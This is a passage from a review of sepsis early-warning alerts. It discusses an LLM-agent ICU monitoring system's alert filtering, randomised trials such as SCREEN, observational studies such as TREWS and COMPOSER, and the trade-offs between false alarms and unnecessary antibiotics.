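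Gupta and colleagues recommend that staff watch a patient more closely after a warning and begin treatment after an alert. This would recover some of the lost time, but staff who see every warning also see all the false alarms the rule was meant to remove.

Muting, by contrast, removes repeat alerts on any patient, septic or not, so it does little for the PPV.

### Agents that remember earlier alerts

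A fixed mute period lasts the same time whatever happens to the patient. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system of language-model agents that monitors intensive care patients. One agent turns the clinicians' instructions and published guidelines into a monitoring plan. Every hour, another updates a stored record of the patient's condition and treatment, and a third proposes alerts. Two more answer clinicians' questions and write a summary every 12 hours.

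A fixed rule, not a language model, decides whether to send each proposed alert. It blocks a warning that a patient may need a treatment they are already receiving. It also blocks a repeat alert about an unresolved problem, unless new evidence shows that the patient has worsened. If the problem resolves and returns, the system can alert again. In one case, it alerted when a patient's mean arterial pressure was 64 mmHg. The pressure recovered to 67 and then fell to 60, and the system sent a new warning 79 minutes before doctors restarted a vasopressor.

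Yang and colleagues replayed 100 past stays, showing the system only what was in the record at each hour. They tested whether it could anticipate 61 new treatments, such as vasopressors or ventilation, and detect 175 episodes of organ dysfunction, which included sepsis and kidney injury. They compared it with simple threshold rules and with the same language model working as a single agent, without the shared memory or the rule for repeats.

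| | Treatments anticipated | Treatment alerts | Organ dysfunction detected | Organ dysfunction alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICUGuardian | 78.7% | 271 | 71.4% | 319 |
| Single agent, same language model | 41.0% | 876 | 13.1% | 227 |
| Threshold rule, muted for 12 hours | Not tested | Not tested | 69.7% | 714 |
| Threshold rule, no muting | Not tested | Not tested | 84.6% | About 6,700 |

ICUGuardian detected about as many episodes of organ dysfunction as the muted threshold rule, with fewer than half the alerts. The unmuted rule detected more, but with an unmanageable number of alerts. For treatments, blocking repeat alerts caused only one of the 13 misses. In seven others, the system had detected the abnormality but classified the patient as not yet meeting the criteria for treatment.

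Some of this gain may not need a language model. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that grouping alerts into episodes cut their number about tenfold for an ordinary risk score. Yang and colleagues found that removing either the stored patient record or the repeat rule made ICUGuardian substantially worse. Adding the repeat rule to a conventional sepsis model would be a useful further test.

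False alarms remained common. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72%) matched no eligible treatment, and for 128 of those the patient never received that treatment during the stay. Most of the 128 coincided with a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure, but that doesn't establish that the patient needed treatment. Three intensive care physicians judged the timing acceptable in 82.6% of their ratings, but they reviewed only 46 alerts, each paired with a treatment that eventually started, so their ratings don't measure how annoying the other alerts would have been.

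In the replay, as in a working unit, the system made decisions every hour without seeing what happened later. But the researchers favoured stays in which something went wrong, which raises the share of correct alerts, and left out stays shorter than three days. The system also had no doctors' notes or bedside observations. Nobody acted on its alerts, so the test does not show how staff would respond or whether patients would benefit.

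It also provides little evidence about early warning of sepsis. The main results combine sepsis with other organ dysfunction, and an alert counted as correct if it came within two hours of onset. Because the Sepsis-3 label depends on doctors' orders, an alert could count as a success even if the doctors had already recognised the infection.

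## Whether alerts improve outcomes

Sepsis alerts may save lives, but the evidence is weaker than the headline results suggest. In the largest randomised trial, an alert on hospital wards reduced deaths by 15% after statistical adjustment, but unadjusted death rates were almost the same with and without it. In several smaller trials, patients received antibiotics slightly sooner with alerts, but the trials were too small to measure an effect on deaths. Studies without randomisation report larger benefits, though some of the benefit probably comes from differences between the groups of patients. Only a few small trials have been done in intensive care.

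### The SCREEN trial on hospital wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, SCREEN, which covered 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software alerted staff when a patient met two of the three qSOFA criteria within 12 hours, and it guided them through a bedside assessment and steps such as measuring lactate. On control wards, the same software ran without alerting staff.

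Every ward began as a control ward and switched to visible alerts at a randomly chosen time, an arrangement called a stepped-wedge design. The plan in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* was to divide 45 wards into nine groups of five and switch on one more group every two months. Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, gives these results:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
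|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | Relative risk 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| "Code blue" emergency call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |
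| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |

The adjusted result corresponds to one death avoided for every 206 admissions, although the raw death rate in the first row did not fall. The two results can differ because most patients with visible alerts came late in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19 (11.8% of the alert group at admission, compared with 5.2% of the control group).

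Suppose that, without alerts, the pandemic would have raised mortality from 3.0% in the first half of the trial to 3.7% in the second. Suppose also that a tenth of patients in the first half and nine-tenths in the second were on wards with visible alerts, and that the alerts cut deaths by 15%. Raw mortality would then be 3.1% both with and without visible alerts. The benefit would appear only in a comparison of patients admitted at the same time.

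The researchers used a statistical model to make that comparison, but the first and last periods of the trial contribute little to it, because no ward had visible alerts in the first and, under the plan, every ward had them in the last. The adjustment also works best if the pandemic affected all wards equally, which it didn't, because the hospitals set some wards aside for COVID-19 patients and turned others into intensive care units. The researchers left out data from the converted wards, but a different adjustment for the rest could still give a noticeably different answer. The trial could also have understated the alerts' benefit, because staff acknowledged about 12% of the control group's alerts, which were supposed to be hidden. This happened partly because patients moved between wards.

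If the adjusted figures are right, visible alerts led to about five fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions, but also to about seven more patients starting kidney replacement therapy (dialysis or a similar treatment) and one or two more *C. difficile* infections. Some of the additional dialysis patients may have been people who would otherwise have died, but at most five of the seven. *electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, notes that the rise in code blue calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests.

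### Smaller trials and the speed of treatment

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested the first Epic model in a Cleveland emergency department over five months in 2019. The study randomised 598 patients to standard sepsis care or to the same care with a flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, with a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Hospital Healthcare reports that neither hospital mortality (p = 0.086) nor length of stay (p = 0.124) differed significantly.

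The California estimates imply that giving antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner would avoid about three deaths per 1,000 patients with severe sepsis, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The result is still encouraging for a model that missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the model, since the message went straight to someone who could help get the drug to the patient. The trial tested the two together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

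*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learned alert at a Thai hospital. Among septic patients, 68.4% of the 256 in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of the 318 in the control group. The median time was only four minutes shorter with the alert, at 46 minutes rather than 50. The typical patient received antibiotics within an hour even without the alert, so it could help mainly the slowest cases. The share treated within three hours was 94.5% in the alert group and 89.0% in the control group.

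A trial by Scott and colleagues found no benefit from showing staff an alert for septic shock. They switched on the visible alert across sites in random order, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026). About 39% of patients received early sepsis treatment whether or not staff could see the alert. Showing the alert also made no material difference to the time to antibiotics or to how many patients went into shock within 24 hours.

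A pooled analysis completed before the SCREEN results came out covered seven randomised trials and 3,409 septic patients. Its odds ratio for death was 0.84, close to SCREEN's relative risk, but the confidence interval of 0.60 to 1.18 is compatible with anything from a large benefit to some harm. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them only about five minutes sooner on average.

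### Intensive care

The largest reported effect on deaths comes from a very small trial run in two San Francisco intensive care units from December 2016 to February 2017. The hospital's rule-based sepsis detector covered all 142 patients. For 67 of them, a machine-learned model also triggered a phone call to the charge nurse when its risk score passed 80. Six of those 67 patients died (9.0%), compared with 16 of the other 75 (21.3%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days with the model and 13.0 without.

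The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A standard two-sided test would double the p-value for length of stay, the trial's main outcome, from 0.042 to 0.084, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths avoided would be about 1 to 24 per 100 patients, and one more death in the alert group would make it include zero. Employees of the company that developed the model helped design the trial and analyse its results.

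*Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a trial with 305 patients in Malmö, Sweden. The trial mainly tested the accuracy of a machine-learned model, so the model made predictions for everyone but showed alerts for only one group. Within four hours of an alert, four patients in that group started antibiotics (7.3%), compared with five patients whose alerts were hidden (9.8%). Cultures and fluids were also no more common with visible alerts. There was no sign that the alerts changed treatment, though the numbers are very small.

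Two older intensive care trials tested rule-based alerts. Hooper and colleagues (2012) found no improvement in the time to complete sepsis care or in length of stay. Semler and colleagues (2015) found no significant difference in how soon treatment began, and clinicians made little use of the system.

Combining trials with non-randomised studies gives a similar ranking of settings. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, which covers 36 studies published up to 2021, estimates that alerts reduce the risk of death by 32% in emergency departments and 29% on wards. The estimated reduction in intensive care is only 10%, with a confidence interval from a 27% reduction to an 11% increase. A smaller benefit in intensive care is plausible because each nurse watches only a few patients, doctors are close by, and many patients are already on antibiotics when an alert fires.

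### Comparisons without randomisation

Thirty of those 36 studies did not randomise patients. The researchers used them to form a starting estimate, updated it with the six randomised trials, and concluded that alerts reduce deaths by 29%. A newer analysis by Kim and colleagues, cited in Kshatri's *From AUC to Action* (2026), pooled 22 emergency department studies and found a 19% reduction. The reliability of these figures depends on which patients the individual studies compared.

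The best-known of these studies evaluated TREWS, a machine-learning alert developed at Johns Hopkins University that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

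Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the 3.3 points reflect the difference between a quick response and a slow or missing one, not the benefit of installing the software. As in the studies of antibiotic timing, the two groups may also differ in ways the record doesn't show. Clinicians probably confirm alerts fastest when the infection is obvious or the shift is quiet, which makes a quick response look more useful than it is, but they also hurry to the sickest patients, which has the opposite effect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the TREWS research a prospective multisite trial, which could wrongly suggest that patients were randomly assigned to a quick response.

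In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared septic patients treated before and after the COMPOSER model went live. The study covered 6,217 patients at two San Diego emergency departments, over 705 days before the launch and 145 days after. Alerts went to the nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. They report a death rate 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, or 22 lives saved in five months.

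Mortality fell from 10.3% before the alert's launch to 9.5% after it, a drop of 0.8 points. The estimated reduction is 1.9 points because it compares the 9.5% with a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. A rise is believable, since the alert went live in December and the period after it was mostly winter and early spring. But the forecast's 95% interval ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed rate was only just outside it. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital and not at the other, although both improved their compliance with the standard steps of sepsis care.

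Even the 0.8-point fall could have a cause other than the alert. The departments recorded about 7.2 septic patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after, or about 110 more over the 145 days than at the old rate. If the extra patients were mild cases that doctors would previously have missed, and 2% of them died, average mortality would have dropped from 10.3% to 9.5% without the alert saving anyone. Median SOFA scores and lactate levels at onset were the same in both periods, which counts against a large change in severity, but adding one mild case for every ten others would barely move a median. A bad season for infections could also explain the extra patients.

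In the COMPOSER data, clearer cases also got faster responses. For a typical 80-year-old patient, Boussina and colleagues estimate 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics if the nurse answered the alert with "Will Notify MD Immediately", and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "No Infection Suspected". Some of that difference may come from the nurse's call to the doctor, but much of it is probably because the first group of patients had clearer signs of sepsis.

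In *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network*, Honeyford and colleagues (2020) found that the odds of death among flagged patients were 24% lower after the alert was introduced. Counting deaths among flagged patients is safer than counting them among patients diagnosed with sepsis. If the alert rule stays the same, greater awareness of sepsis can add mild cases to the flagged group only if staff measure vital signs or lactate more often, which gives the rule more chances to fire. However, this method can't separate the alert's effect from other improvements in care over time. If a hospital trains its staff, hires more nurses and switches on an alert in the same year, a comparison with the previous year measures the combined effect of all three.

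### Deaths fell by more than treatment changed

If alerts save lives by getting septic patients treated sooner, large falls in mortality should come with large changes in treatment. In the most favourable studies they didn't:

| Study | Change in treatment | Deaths avoided per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN, patients who triggered an alert | 7.6 more per 100 had fluids within 12 hours, and 8.6 more had new antibiotics during the ward stay | About 3.3, if they received all the benefit |
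| San Francisco intensive care trial | Antibiotics 2.8 hours sooner, among the half of patients who had any | 12.4 |
| COMPOSER, septic patients | 1.8 more per 100 had antibiotics within the recommended time | 1.9 |

For SCREEN, the 3.3 comes from dividing the adjusted reduction in deaths by the number of patients with visible alerts (4,299). To explain that reduction, antibiotics would have to have saved more than a third of the patients who received additional antibiotics, or about one in five at the lower end of the confidence interval. In San Francisco, treating patients 2.8 hours sooner would avoid only about two deaths per 100 patients, even using the California estimate for septic shock. In San Diego, the reported number of deaths avoided is slightly larger than the number of additional patients who got antibiotics on time, so those patients can't account for the whole reduction. Other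 patients may have got antibiotics sooner but would have met the time limit anyway, and this measure doesn't count them.

One explanation is that the studies exaggerate the effect on deaths, by chance in San Francisco and because of the adjustment or forecasting methods in the other two. The second explanation is that alerts help patients in ways besides prompting antibiotics and fluids. For example, a nurse who comes to check for sepsis may find a bleed, a blocked airway or a patient who needs intensive care.

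In *Rule-Based Electronic Sepsis Alerts Identify High-Risk Patients Despite Poor Diagnostic Accuracy*, Lowney, Hirth and colleagues studied a sepsis alert across 142,053 adult admissions to a Melbourne hospital. Only a third of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and it missed nearly three-quarters of sepsis cases. Yet 6% of flagged patients died, compared with 0.8% of the others, and 13% went to intensive care, compared with 2%. Flagged patients who did not have sepsis were often still in danger. The hospital switched the alert off, partly because of these results and partly because the pandemic was approaching.

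A trial of alerts for any kind of deterioration gives this idea some support. NEJM Journal Watch describes the trial, which randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to work with or without an early-warning system based on nurses' record-keeping. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others. The trial wasn't about sepsis, so it can't show how many septic patients benefited.

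Hospitals in Korea phased in software that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports results for 8,336 admissions with sepsis. Mortality was 6.7% with the software and 9.8% without it, and the relative reduction was 22% after adjustment. Among all patients with alerts, doctors started or strengthened antibiotics only 2.6 hours sooner on average, with a confidence interval from about 11 hours sooner to 5 hours later. Staff may have helped patients with sepsis in other ways, but care could also have improved between the stages for reasons unrelated to the software.

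### When an accurate alert changes little

An alert helps a septic patient only if nobody has started treatment and someone then acts on it. A less accurate alert can therefore do more good than an accurate one. Take two invented systems and 1,000 septic patients:

| | More sensitive alert | Less sensitive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 850 | 400 |
| Flagged and not yet under treatment | 170 (a fifth) | 200 (half) |
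| Staff act on the alert | 51 (30%) | 160 (80%) |

The second system speeds up treatment for three times as many patients, despite missing 60% of cases. This might be because a pharmacist or a dedicated nurse follows up its alerts, or because it fires early in the illness. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a real case of weak response, in which staff at a large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for 73% of patients who triggered one. Staff can acknowledge an alert without examining the patient, but an alert can't help if nobody opens it.

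The same example shows why so many trials find no effect on deaths. If each of the 160 patients gets antibiotics three hours sooner, the California estimate for severe sepsis implies that this would prevent about two deaths per 1,000 septic patients. If 10% of septic patients die, a trial would need nearly 400,000 septic patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. Smaller trials can measure how much sooner treatment begins, but most research doesn't measure even that. Of 11 studies of emergency department alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to care or patients after the alert went live. Kshatri argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, including its effect on workload and overtreatment, rather than by its AUROC.

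Gallo and colleagues measured the effect of an alert without hiding it from anyone. Their study, which *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* also describes, concerns a general deterioration score that prompts a nurse and a doctor to meet when it passes a threshold. If the threshold were 60, a patient who scores 61 would be almost as ill as one who scores 59, but only the first would trigger a meeting. Any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert. They found that escalations of care dropped by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold.

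This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, would suit sepsis alerts. It estimates the benefit only for patients close to the threshold, but those are the patients affected when a hospital moves it. If patients just above the threshold do no better than those just below, the hospital could probably raise it without causing harm. If they do much better, lowering it may be worthwhile, provided staff can handle the extra alerts.

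### False alarms and unnecessary antibiotics

Most of these studies measured the benefits to patients with sepsis in more detail than the downsides for everyone else. Boussina and colleagues did not evaluate what happened to patients without sepsis, including whether they received unnecessary antibiotics. They did count the alerts, and found 235 a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without responding, and their responses stayed consistent for all five months. That is a good sign for a system with so few alerts, but it may not apply to one that sends each nurse several a day.

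The San Francisco researchers chose not to track the model's accuracy during their trial, because an alert that led to treatment early enough to prevent severe sepsis would look like a false alarm. They reported no harm from the alerts, but with 67 patients in the alert group, they could easily have missed an uncommon harm.

The two trials with the best information on treatment differ slightly on whether alerts increase it. In Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues found no difference in how many patients received antibiotics or fluids, so the alert seems to have led to earlier treatment but not more of it. In SCREEN, 80.8% of patients who triggered a visible alert received new antibiotics during their ward stay, compared with 72.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. Across all admissions, though, patients in both groups averaged almost 84 of the 90 days without antibiotics. The additional courses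 may have been short, or doctors may have stopped others sooner. Greater antibiotic use could explain the rise in *C. difficile* infections but not the fall in resistant organisms.

*Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* follows patients after about 576 positive screens. Doctors documented a new infection as the reason for starting or strengthening antibiotics in 76 cases (13.2%). In another 17 (3.0%), antibiotics continued for more than three days with no apparent infection. That is about 4.5 new infections for each long course that was probably unnecessary. The true ratio may be worse, because only 19 of the 38 pneumonias met the full diagnostic criteria. If the other 19 patients had no infection, there would be 57 real infections and 36 unnecessary courses. The study had no group without screening, so some of these patients might have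 received the same antibiotics anyway. Its count of unnecessary courses also leaves out any that doctors stopped within three days.
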